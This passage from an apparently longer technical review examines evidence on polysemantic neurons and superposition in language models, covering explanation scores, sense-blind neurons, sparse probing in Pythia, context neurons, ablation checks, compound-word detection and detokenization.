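Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets of top sentences from coordinates, 82% of the 33 sets from random directions in the same space, and 14% of the 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. Coordinates had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

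Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the space, so the neighbours change when the collection does. This arrangement affects Geva and colleagues' count too. They required three matching examples because that many are unlikely to match by chance among randomly drawn sentences, but top examples can match because they lie close together, even if the direction represents nothing in the network.

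The remedy is to repeat the whole procedure on a second corpus and on random directions. BERT's final-layer coordinates belong to the residual stream, so the 80% and 82% figures may not be as close for MLP neurons, which did better than random directions in Gurnee and colleagues' test. Counting patterns per MLP neuron still requires the same comparison, because otherwise there is no way to know how many patterns the procedure would find in a meaningless direction.

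### Missing features and poor descriptions

Sampling can also make a count too low. If a feature occurs once in a million tokens and a researcher looks at 100,000, the chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. If the researcher misses it, the neuron appears to respond to fewer features than it does. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* acknowledges that its descriptions depend on the corpus and may miss rare patterns. Its method can also miss brief patterns, because it ranks passages by the neuron's average activation over 512 tokens. A passage with an activation of 10 on one token and zero on the rest averages 0.02, so it ranks below a passage with an activation of 0.05 on every token. When researchers miss features for these reasons, the count keeps rising as they add text or switch to another corpus.

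The opposite mistake is to treat a poor description as evidence of a polysemantic neuron. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to four unrelated, independent features that are equally common. A perfect description of one of them has a correlation of 0.5 with the neuron's activation (in general, one over the square root of the number of features). Suppose another neuron responds to a single rare feature, such as a semicolon, but its description is four times too broad and predicts activity at four equally common punctuation marks. The correlation is again about 0.5, so the score can't distinguish a polysemantic neuron from a monosemantic one whose description is too broad.

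A high explanation score also doesn't rule out a second feature. If a neuron responds to two equally common features, a perfect description of one has a correlation of 0.71 with the neuron's activity, which accounts for half the variance. Some of Bills and colleagues' 5,203 best-explained neurons could therefore also respond to more than one feature.

There is good evidence that weak descriptions lower the scores. Bills and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's explanations were often too broad. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the study that average scores rose with more capable explainer models, and that humans still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. Scores also rose when the neurons came from models trained with different activation functions, so they depend on the neurons too. Liu and colleagues let a language model revise each description up to five times after receiving its score.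 This raised the average correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, while the neurons and the number of concepts stayed the same.

Writing several descriptions doesn't solve this problem. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* tests each description by having a language model write new text that fits it and comparing how strongly the neuron activates on that text and on ordinary text. The score is the chance that the matching text produces the higher activation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In GPT-2 XL, each neuron's best description out of five scored 0.85 on average, but the mean over all five was only 0.65. Giving neurons the descriptions of other neurons lowered the mean to 0.52. In Llama, the mean was 0.52 even for neurons' own descriptions. For a typical Llama neuron, text that fits most of the five descriptions therefore fails to activate it more than ordinary text does,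 and differences among the descriptions are weak evidence that the neuron has several features.

Taking the best of five descriptions also inflates the method's score. In GPT-2 XL, the best of five borrowed descriptions scored 0.65, about the same as a single description written with Bills and colleagues' method (0.64).

### Shared word forms

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* measures how far shared word forms account for mixed neurons. Its experiment compares pairs of sentences that share a word, a meaning, both or neither:

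| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" as a lender in both sentences | "bank" as a lender and "bank" as a riverside |
| **Different word** | "bank" and "lender" | "bank" and "dance" |

The sentences came from SemCor, a collection in which people labelled the sense of each word. The experimenters chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses. For each pair of sentences, they recorded the activation of every MLP neuron in a layer at the target word and measured the cosine similarity of the two lists of activations (their dot product after scaling both to length 1). If neurons mainly represented meanings, "bank" in its financial sense and "lender" should produce more similar activations than the two senses of "bank".

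In all nine models tested, from BERT with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2 with 70 billion, two senses of the same word, such as "bank", had more similar activations than two synonyms. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. Pairs with the same word and meaning had the highest similarity, and pairs that shared neither had the lowest. The result held when the experimenters measured which neurons were active instead of how strongly, and when they tested three of the models on sentences from Wikipedia.

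To measure the effect, they divided the difference between the same-word and synonym conditions by the difference between the highest and lowest conditions. This ratio fell from 0.74 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.29 in its last, and from 0.91 to about 0.25 in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Part of the effect is expected, since a model starts with one vector per token whatever the token means. The ratio for GPT-2's token vectors is 0.71, well above the ratio in its later layers. The models only partly separate the senses as they process the text.

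The experimenters then classed individual neurons as blind to sense if their average activation on the two senses differed by less than half a standard deviation, and as selective if it differed by more than two standard deviations. Fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons were selective. The experimenters also identified, without using the sense labels, neurons that responded reliably to one word and less to others. Of these, 67% were blind to sense and 0.1% were selective.

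They next tested whether the distinction matters to GPT-2's predictions by replacing the activations of small groups of neurons with their averages. Replacing the neurons selective for the second sense raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts the text) by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Replacing the neurons selective for the first sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. But replacing random neurons lowered perplexity by 0.64 and 0.32, so only the increase of 2.62 clearly stands out from the noise.

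In sentences with ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word form, though that figure doesn't apply to text in general. When the experimenters corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word forms, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged GPT-2 neurons no longer counted as polysemantic. They consider this a lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word.

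Being blind to sense also doesn't prove that a unit represents a word form. The experimenters applied the same test to sparse autoencoders and classed between 18% and 36% of the latents active on these words as blind to sense. One such latent, in a GPT-2 autoencoder, responds similarly to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. It can't be detecting a particular word, but it may represent something very general or a mixture of many things.

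### From mixed neurons to the number of features

Many neurons will probably still respond to unrelated things after the checks for random directions, poor descriptions and shared words. A high count would support the first of the five claims about superposition, that neurons are mixed. It would also show that a list of neurons is a poor guide to what a layer represents.

Counting the neurons that respond to unrelated features can't establish that features outnumber neurons, because the count doesn't include how many neurons each feature activates. Suppose each of the 3,072 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 small responds to four features, which makes 12,288 neuron-feature pairs. If each feature activates one neuron, the layer represents 12,288 features, four times its number of neurons. If each feature activates four neurons, the layer represents 3,072 features, and if each activates sixteen,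 it represents 768. An annotator who examined the neurons one at a time would report four features per neuron in all three cases.

Superposition and rotation can both produce polysemanticity, although *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of these methods, calls it "a consequence of superposition". To tell the two causes apart, a researcher has to find all the neurons that respond to a feature, and do the same for many other features.

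## Probing for one feature with a few neurons

Sparse probing is a way to find the neurons that respond to a chosen feature, such as "this text is French". A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the feature is present, and a sparse probe may use at most k neurons. If one neuron predicts the feature almost perfectly, the feature may have a dedicated neuron. If the probe needs several, the feature may be spread across them. Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million parameters (12,288 neurons) to 6.9 billion (524,288 neurons).

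### The procedure

1. Collect text that has the feature and text that lacks it, including hard negatives, which resemble the positive examples.
2. Run the model and record the activations of every neuron in a layer. For a feature of whole passages, such as their language, average each neuron's activation over the passage.
3. Select k neurons.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the k activations into the probability that the feature is present.
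5. Score its predictions on text that played no part in the fitting.
6. Repeat for other values of k and for every layer, and plot the best layer's score against k.

The negative examples determine what the probe can distinguish. Suppose the feature is "politician". If the negatives are all names of other people, a neuron that responds to anything political, including "the Democratic Party", will look like a politician neuron. If the negatives are random words, so will a neuron that responds to any person's name, because few random words are names. The negatives therefore need to include both names of people who aren't politicians and political text that doesn't name a politician.

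Selecting the neurons is the most computationally demanding step. A layer of 3,072 neurons contains about 4.8 billion different sets of three. The fastest method ranks neurons by the difference between their average activations on positive and negative examples, but it scores each neuron separately and may pick several that carry the same information. Adaptive thresholding starts with a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, refits the probe on them and repeats with a smaller k. One run gives the whole curve of probe performance against k, which Gurnee and colleagues computed from k = 256 down to k = 1. For small k they also used an algorithm that can prove that no other set of k neurons fits better. To limit the computation, they gave it only 50 preselected neurons and one minute per problem, and it often ran out of time at larger k.

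They scored the probes with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the positive examples that it finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a probe with a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1 scores 0.4. These are the average scores over all models and features, using the best layer for each:

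| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Difference in average activation | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Largest weights in a probe on many neurons | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Optimal selection, with a time limit | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The selection method made little difference, and random neurons scored surprisingly high. A score of 0.76 with eight neurons is therefore no evidence that the feature is specifically related to those eight.

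Single neurons are also informative in newer models. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, ran one-neuron probes on 113 tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and programming languages, in eight Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They measured AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The average AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.86.

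The selection method matters more when concepts are correlated. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) repeats the comparison with correlated concepts and reports that choosing neurons by the weights of a larger probe worked better at small k, but choosing them by the simple difference in averages generally overtook it between k = 5 and k = 10. Gurnee and colleagues found the opposite order. A curve that rises steeply under one method may be flatter under the other, so it is worth drawing the curve with both.

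### Union, intersection or superposition

If a feature is in superposition, we would expect a probe for it to score low at k = 1 and high at a larger k. The same curve also appears when the feature being probed for is a union or an intersection of simpler features that each have their own neuron.

"Athlete" is an example of a union. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in Pythia that responded to the names of particular kinds of athletes, such as baseball or basketball players. If a layer has one neuron for each of five equally common sports, and none of these neurons responds to other people, a probe with one neuron finds a fifth of the athletes with no false positives, so its F1 is 0.33. Each further neuron finds another fifth of the athletes.

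Their example of an intersection is "living female soccer player". They found single neurons that responded to a person's gender and to whether the person was alive, so a model could plausibly represent this feature with three neurons, for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". Suppose each property holds independently for half of the people in the dataset. The soccer neuron is active for every positive example, but also for three times as many soccer players who are dead, male or both.

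| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union of five sports | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Intersection of three properties | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

A feature in superposition can produce the pattern in the second row. For example, it might activate three neurons, each of which also responds to unrelated things that together make up half of the text. Each neuron alone then gives many false alarms, but only the feature reliably activates all three.

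Precision and recall at k = 1 are enough to distinguish the union from the other two cases. The baseball neuron detects athletes with perfect precision but low recall. The soccer neuron, like a neuron in superposition, has perfect recall but low precision. Gurnee and colleagues interpret compound words such as "social security" as a case of superposition, and every neuron they found for these words had higher recall than precision.

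They suggest a more direct test for unions: checking whether the neurons fire together. A baseball player activates the baseball neuron but not the basketball neuron, whereas the neurons for a feature in superposition would be active at the same time. But a living female soccer player also activates the neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer player" at once, so the test can't distinguish an intersection from superposition. Shi and colleagues make the same point about the evidence from Pythia, which a conjunction of finer features could also explain.

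Ruling out an intersection requires checking how the neurons respond to text without the feature. The "female" neuron should respond to women in general, and a probe for "female" should find it at k = 1. A neuron in superposition should respond to several unrelated things. This check again faces the difficulties of describing neurons, and it also requires guessing which properties make up the intersection. An intersection of three properties that nobody has thought to probe for would look like superposition. Its neurons may also lie in different layers, so a probe that reads one layer at a time would miss some of them.

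A fourth possibility is that the model's feature doesn't match the label. In Pythia 6.9B, a probe for passive verbs found a neuron that responded to every passive verb, but also to neighbouring prepositions and to some past participles that modify a noun. A probe for verbs in general found a neuron that responded to most verbs but not to passive ones. Each neuron may follow one consistent grammatical category that differs from the ones linguists use. The athlete neurons were mislabelled too. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation by token and found that most responded to anything about their sport, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

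### High scores for the wrong feature

A score close to 1 at k = 1 can be misleading as well, because a probing dataset contains a much higher proportion of positive examples than ordinary text. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the neuron responds to every title token and to 0.2% of other tokens. In a test set with 1,000 title tokens and 3,000 others, it produces about six false positives, and its F1 is above 0.99. In a million tokens of ordinary text with the same 1,000 title tokens, it responds to about 2,000 other tokens, so titles account for a third of its activations. Random negatives include too few section headings to reveal the problem.

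In a more extreme case, Shabalin and Piotrowski probed for 1,500 two-word phrases and found that the best neurons had an average AUC of 0.988. But in a large collection of web text, the passage that activated each chosen neuron most strongly contained the target phrase in close to 0% of cases. When they used a dictionary of learned directions, trained to imitate the MLP layer, instead of neurons, the figure was 75.6%. They conclude that a probe can score highly on a concept that the chosen unit doesn't represent.

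An AUC of 0.988 means that a random negative example outranks a random positive one 1.2% of the time. If the negatives resemble ordinary text and a phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens, about 1,200 other tokens will outrank each occurrence on average. The neuron can therefore distinguish the phrase from a balanced set of alternatives, but it is almost useless for finding the phrase in ordinary text.

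The result rules out dedicated neurons for these phrases but is consistent with superposition. The neurons that jointly detect "social security" in Pythia also respond to unrelated text, sometimes more strongly, so most of them would fail a check of the one passage that activates each neuron most. Groups of neurons might still encode the phrases in the newer models. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its neurons for each token, the chosen neurons passed the check in 20.1% of cases. The model has about 92,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B, and Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute its higher pass rate to the additional neurons.

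### Context neurons

Some features seem to need only one neuron. Gurnee and colleagues expected this of context features, such as the language of a passage, which are present at most of its tokens. While a compound word is present at one token and excludes all other compound words there, French is present for hundreds of tokens alongside many other features, so any feature that shared its neuron would often interfere with it. Context also helps predict nearly every token, and in the toy models the most important features tended to get their own dimensions.

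They probed for nine languages in the proceedings of the European Parliament, nine programming languages, and nine sources of text, such as US patents. For many of these contexts they found neurons that were active almost nowhere else. Because the probes used activations averaged over passages, a neuron for French nouns could have looked like one for French, so they also recorded activations token by token. One neuron in the seventh layer of the 1B model responded to the word "return", a keyword in many programming languages, only in Go code. They think such neurons help the model tell apart identical tokens that mean different things in different contexts.

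To test whether the models use these neurons, they set one to zero for every token and measured the loss, the penalty for poor next-token predictions. In the 70M model, removing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. In the 6.9B model, removing a single French neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons and the effect was 40 times smaller, but two models are too few to establish a relationship.

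The 8% is good evidence that a single neuron matters for French in the small model. The 0.2% in the large model is harder to interpret. The large model may represent French with many neurons, or this neuron may have a narrower role than its counterpart in the small model. Probing finds a good French detector in both models, so it doesn't reveal this difference in how much the neuron matters.

Gurnee and colleagues call these context neurons seemingly monosemantic and stress that they can't prove it. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons are inactive in comments. Excluding a rare second feature would require searching billions of tokens. Superposition makes such a feature plausible, because something that almost never occurs in French text could share the neuron with little interference. Context neurons therefore show only that some features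 come close to having their own neuron.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Ablation doesn't always confirm a probe's findings. When Gurnee and colleagues removed single neurons that indicated a person's gender or occupation, or whether they were alive, the model's ability to classify people by these facts hardly changed. The neurons may only respond to a fact that earlier layers have already computed, or other neurons may duplicate them.

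*Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends checking for duplicates by fitting a new probe to the activations after the ablation. If the new probe still finds the feature, the ablation left a usable copy behind, and a small effect on the model is no evidence that the feature is unimportant. In that paper's experiments, erasing a whole subspace instead of a single direction made every newly fitted linear probe fail, and measured this way, the models relied on the representations that probes could read. For the French neuron in the 6.9B model, a refitted probe would show whether the 0.2% reflects the importance of French or only that of one neuron.

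Duplicates also make the selected neurons somewhat arbitrary. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that a tiny group of neurons detects and controls hallucination (a model making up false content). They asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. They then trained a probe on all 348,160 of its neurons, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Between 4 and 9 neurons kept nonzero weights, depending on the question set. These neurons had an AUC of 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions from web searches.

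Of 22 neurons that the probe selected in three runs, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron it had left out. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe on random resamples of the data, any two selections shared on average between 45% and 69% of their combined neurons. The probe seems to pick a few neurons from groups of similar ones, and slightly different data leads it to pick different ones.

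Their ablation evidence is weak. Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant change. But switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of the drop is specific to the selected neurons. In MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while switching off random neurons raised it. Amplifying the selected neurons also lowered accuracy in both models, so hallucination doesn't simply rise or fall with their activation.

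Methods that choose neurons by their effect on the output give stronger causal evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. In questions that require the model to work out a city's state and then the state's capital, small sets of neurons encoded single steps, and changing their activations changed the answer. These experiments show that a model can depend on small groups of neurons, but not how many other features the same neurons serve.

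### More features than neurons

Sparse probing tests one feature at a time, so it can show that a feature is spread over several neurons but can't by itself show that features outnumber neurons. The smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons in each of its six layers, more than ten times the number of features in the Pythia study. Shi and colleagues point out that the study didn't attempt to recover more features than neurons. The 1,500 phrases in the newer experiment are also fewer than the neurons in one layer of any model involved.

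If every feature used three neurons, 100 features would need at most 300 neurons, and no two features would have to share a neuron. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, some sharing would be unavoidable with 683 or more features, but features would outnumber neurons only with 2,049 or more. A convincing test would have to probe one layer for thousands of features and recover them all from ordinary text with a single decoder. Using a separate probe for each feature is an easier test, because each probe only has to reject its own negative examples.

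In principle, one could estimate the total number of features by combining the two kinds of neuron study, dividing the number of neuron-feature pairs by the number of neurons per feature. But the k at which a probing curve flattens is a poor measure of neurons per feature, because a sparse probe leaves out neurons that duplicate the ones it has chosen. If every feature activates four neurons that respond alike, the probe needs only one of them, and the estimated total is four times too high. Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the selected neurons and probing again until no good ones remain. That would give a better count of the neurons per feature, but it would require many more probes for each feature.

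## Testing how early layers represent multi-token words

The Pythia study examined more than 100 features, and compound words such as "social security" gave the clearest case of several mixed neurons representing one feature together. Gurnee and colleagues found these neurons in the early layers, where the model combines tokens into words and phrases. There are good theoretical reasons to look for superposition in those layers, but the same reasons limit how far the result generalises.

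### Rebuilding words from tokens

Developers fix a model's list of tokens before training, usually with byte-pair encoding, which keeps frequent words whole and splits rarer ones. The pieces often mean nothing by themselves. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama-2-7b, whose tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens, but "hawaii" into four. Phrases and names raise the same problem even when each word is a single token, because neither "social" nor "security" alone indicates a pension.

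The model therefore has to combine tokens into larger units, a process called detokenization. Elhage and co-workers suggested in a separate 2022 paper that this is a main function of early MLP neurons. The units are n-grams, or sequences of n tokens (a bigram has two). A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion bigrams. Most of them never occur, but if only one in 10,000 were worth recognising, there would be 250,000, about 30 times the 8,192 neurons in a layer of Pythia 1B.

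### Why n-grams can share neurons

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, feature B is present without feature A and produces a false reading of A. In simultaneous interference, both are present and distort each other's readings. Suppose the directions of A and B have length 1 and a dot product of 0.5. The readout for A is 1 when only A is present, 0.5 when only B is present, and 1.5 when both are. A neuron can remove the false reading by subtracting 0.5 and applying a ReLU, and doubling the result restores A to 1. But when both features are present, the neuron gives 2, which is twice the correct value for A.

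N-grams of the same length avoid the second problem because only one of them can end at a given token. If the last two tokens are "social security", they can't also be "prime factors". So even when many bigrams share a group of neurons, the network only has to distinguish one of them from the others at each token.

N-grams are also easy to detect. An attention head can copy the previous token's identity to the current position, and a neuron can then compute the AND of "the previous token is *social*" and "the current token is *security*". Each condition is either true or false, so there is a clear gap between the neuron's activation on the full bigram and on only one of its words. Recognising French may instead require adding up many small pieces of evidence, which leaves no such gap.

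The exclusivity is not complete, because at the last token of "social security number" the bigram "security number" is also present, as are any features of the wider context. Exclusivity also makes n-grams an unusually easy case. As the argument about token vectors showed, features that never occur together can share as few as two dimensions. Finding that n-grams share neurons would therefore be only weak evidence about features that often occur together, such as a text's language and its topic.

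### The compound-word experiment

To choose the compounds, Gurnee and colleagues took the thousand most frequent bigrams made only of letters in the test portion of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. They removed any pair in which one word predicted the other with a probability of 0.3 or more. From the rest, they hand-picked 21 whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, including "prime factors", "living room" and "blood pressure".

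The dataset for each compound contained 2,000 passages of 24 tokens that ended with it and two sets of 4,000 control passages. Passages in one control set ended with the compound's first word followed by a different word, and those in the other ended with its second word preceded by a different word. A neuron that responded only to "social" or only to "security" would therefore give false positives on the controls. The probes read the activations at the last token. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first MLP layer receives only the current token and couldn't pass this test.

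Many single neurons in the following layers separated a compound almost perfectly from its controls. But on a much wider sample of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated n-grams. For example, neuron 111 in the second layer of the 70M model responded to "prime factors" and to "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the token "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 passages would have concluded that the neuron detected one German word stem.

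Gurnee and colleagues also show similar mixtures for neuron 0 in the same layer of every Pythia model, which suggests that they didn't have to search for unusual examples.

Simple arithmetic explains why a bigram detector would respond to other bigrams. A simplified neuron might add one number for the previous word and one for the current word, and activate when the total exceeds 1. If it adds 0.6 for each of "social", "security", "prime" and "factors", it detects both "social security" and "prime factors", but it also activates for "social factors" and "prime security". Changing the four numbers can't remove both errors while still detecting both compounds, because the totals for the two unwanted pairs always add up to the same sum as the totals for the two compounds. If both compounds exceed 1, at least one unwanted pair does too. When such a neuron detects several compounds, the model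 needs other neurons to tell them apart.

Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each responded to "social security" and mostly didn't respond to the controls. Each neuron also responded to other text, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their three activations almost perfectly separated "social security" from every other token combination they observed.

Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 4 for "social security" and up to 6 for various other n-grams, but no other n-gram activates more than one of them. The total is then 12 for "social security" and at most 6 for any other n-gram, although no single neuron could distinguish "social security" from the rest. This works only if the other n-grams cannot occur together, because two that activate different neurons could also produce a total of 12.

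A layer could represent a very large number of n-grams this way. If each n-gram used three neurons and no two shared more than one neuron, each pair of neurons could belong to only one n-gram. A layer of 2,048 neurons has about 2.1 million pairs, and each n-gram uses three of them, so there is room for nearly 700,000 n-grams. Graded activations and the unwanted pairs described above would lower this number, but it could be much lower and still exceed the number of neurons.

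### What the experiment supports

The experiment gives good evidence for two of the five claims set out at the beginning, that the neurons are mixed and that several of them together detect a feature much better than the best single neuron. Testing on wider text also makes this result stronger than a high score on a balanced probing dataset. But 21 compounds are too few to show that features outnumber neurons. The argument that they do relies on the enormous number of phrases and names in the training text, which makes superposition likely if the model recognises most of them separately. The experiment didn't measure whether it does.

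Another possibility is that the three neurons represent finer features, such as public administration, personal finance and two-word nouns, whose conjunction is "social security". Each neuron's other triggers would then need something in common. Neuron 111 also responds to "prime factors" and "International Coven", which have no obvious common property. This counts against the explanation for that neuron, although a handful of examples may not reveal the pattern.

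It is also unclear how many neurons the code uses. One to five neurons usually stood out for each compound, but the rest of the top 50 still scored well. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a network may use more neurons than a classifier needs, because a wider gap between the right n-gram and its competitors leaves less noise for later layers. When they added neurons to the probe, its error fell steadily up to a point and then levelled off. They think this point might indicate the true number of neurons per feature. But redundant neurons could produce the same flattening, as they can in any sparse probe.

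### Large weights and negative biases

Examining compounds one at a time is slow, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for a sign of superposition in the model's weights. They derived it from an idealised network that stores n mutually exclusive features in two dimensions and recovers them exactly.

The network places the features at equal distances around a circle of radius α, so that neighbouring directions are 360/n degrees apart. One ReLU neuron reads each feature by taking the dot product with that feature's direction and adding a constant b, the bias. When a feature is present, its own neuron receives α² + b, and a neighbour's neuron receives α² cos(360°/n) + b. Exact recovery requires the first to be 1 and the second to be 0:

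α² + b = 1 and α² cos(360°/n) + b = 0.

All the other neurons receive even less, and the ReLU sets them to zero. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives α² = 1/(1 − cos(360°/n)), and then b = 1 − α². As n grows, neighbouring directions move closer together, so the weights have to grow to amplify the small difference between them, and the bias has to become more negative to cancel their overlap.

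| Features in two dimensions | Weight norm α | Bias b | Product αb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| 10 | 2.29 | −4.24 | −9.7 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 | −11,400 |

Gurnee and colleagues then multiplied the norm of each neuron's input weights by its bias in all seven Pythia models. Neurons with large weights and strongly negative biases were concentrated in the early layers. They concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

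The derivation doesn't quite support that conclusion. The idealised network has as many neurons as features, and each neuron responds to exactly one feature. The features are crowded only in the two-dimensional space that the neurons read from, so the signature points to bottleneck superposition in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect a similar mechanism when features outnumber neurons. They call the weights suggestive evidence and say that something other than superposition could explain the pattern.

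Later work gives reason for caution. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley, et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random initial weights. It counted a neuron as universal if neurons in the other models activated on the same inputs much more consistently than randomly rotated neurons would. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one model qualified. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, and they typically had larger weight norms and more negative biases than others in the same layer.

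The same signature therefore also marks the neurons that look most monosemantic. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports a similar pattern in small networks, where neurons with negative biases were monosemantic and those with positive biases were polysemantic. A large negative bias keeps a neuron inactive on most inputs, which helps it detect any rare pattern, whether or not it also detects others. The GPT-2 comparison was within layers, so superposition could still explain why Pythia's early layers differ from its later ones. But the comparison does mean that we can't infer shared neurons from the weights alone.

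### Dedicated and unused neurons

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses the ReLU, so a neuron is either exactly zero or active. On more than 20 million tokens of varied text, a large share of the neurons in the first half of the network were never active. The share exceeded 70% in some layers of the largest model, while the second half of the network had hardly any such neurons. One would expect the opposite if early layers had to represent far more features than they have neurons, because they would then be likely to use all their neurons.

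Many of the remaining early neurons responded to very few tokens. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if between one and five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and each of those tokens activated it at least 95% of the time. The 66B model had 5,351 token detectors. Most responded to variants of a single word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". Each layer's detectors covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but different layers covered mostly different tokens, and together they covered more than 10,000. The results for bigrams and trigrams were similar, and larger models had more specialised neurons.

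Voita and colleagues think the model can give some patterns dedicated neurons in early layers because there are few enough to represent, while later layers have too many concepts to do the same. This is almost the reverse of the conclusion from Pythia's weights. But dedicated detectors and shared neurons can exist in the same layer, and the 5,351 detectors are a tiny fraction of the largest model's more than two million neurons. The dead neurons are harder to reconcile with superposition, because a layer that leaves most of its neurons unused doesn't seem to be short of them.

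Dead neurons may not be evidence against superposition. A ReLU neuron can get stuck at zero during training and stop learning, so dead neurons may be capacity that training could no longer use. They may also respond to patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens. Voita and colleagues accept this second possibility but point out that rare patterns would then have dedicated neurons, which is still not superposition. The analysis could also have missed rare patterns that activate the token detectors, since its detailed part used just over 5 million tokens and allowed up to 5% of a neuron's activations to come from other tokens. Neuron 111's German word stem became prominent only in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Pythia and OPT also have different activation functions, so the two studies may both be right about their own models, and the level of superposition in early layers remains unsettled.

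### How a word forms at its last token

Other studies examine how models form a distinct representation for a multi-token word. This matters because the argument above relies on the assumption that models recognise a huge vocabulary of such words.

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token and its neighbours from the residual stream. For most tokens in Llama-2-7b, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens after the early layers. Their accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of names such as "Star Wars" and of 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia. They interpret the drop as erasure, a sign that the model replaces the separate tokens with a single unit. But the information may still be present, because a linear probe can also fail when the model starts to store the same information along different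 directions.

They then used erasure to list a model's multi-token units. From 500 Wikipedia articles, the method recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b and 900 for Llama-3-8b. In Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of them were multi-token words or named entities, compared with 5% in Llama-3-8b. The method also missed most of the multi-token words in the articles, so its lists can't be used to estimate how many such units the models represent. Erasure also doesn't test whether the units share neurons or have overlapping directions.

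Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the vector at a multi-token word's last token represents the whole word. They took this vector from the residual stream and inserted it into a new prompt that asked Llama2-7B to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the complete word in 64% of cases. Trying every layer raised this to 77.4%. The remaining 22.6% of words may have no unified representation, or the method may fail to extract it. A vector that only lists the word's tokens could also explain the successes. Feucht and colleagues' results make this less likely, since linear probes become less able to identify the tokens at about the same depth in the same model.

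To trace where the whole-word representation comes from, Kaplan and colleagues also split words that normally have a single token, such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing". For 85% of these words, the vector at the last piece came to resemble the model's token vector for the whole word. When they removed the MLP outputs at that position that already resembled the whole word, which affected about 5% of layers, the rate fell to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little or no effect.

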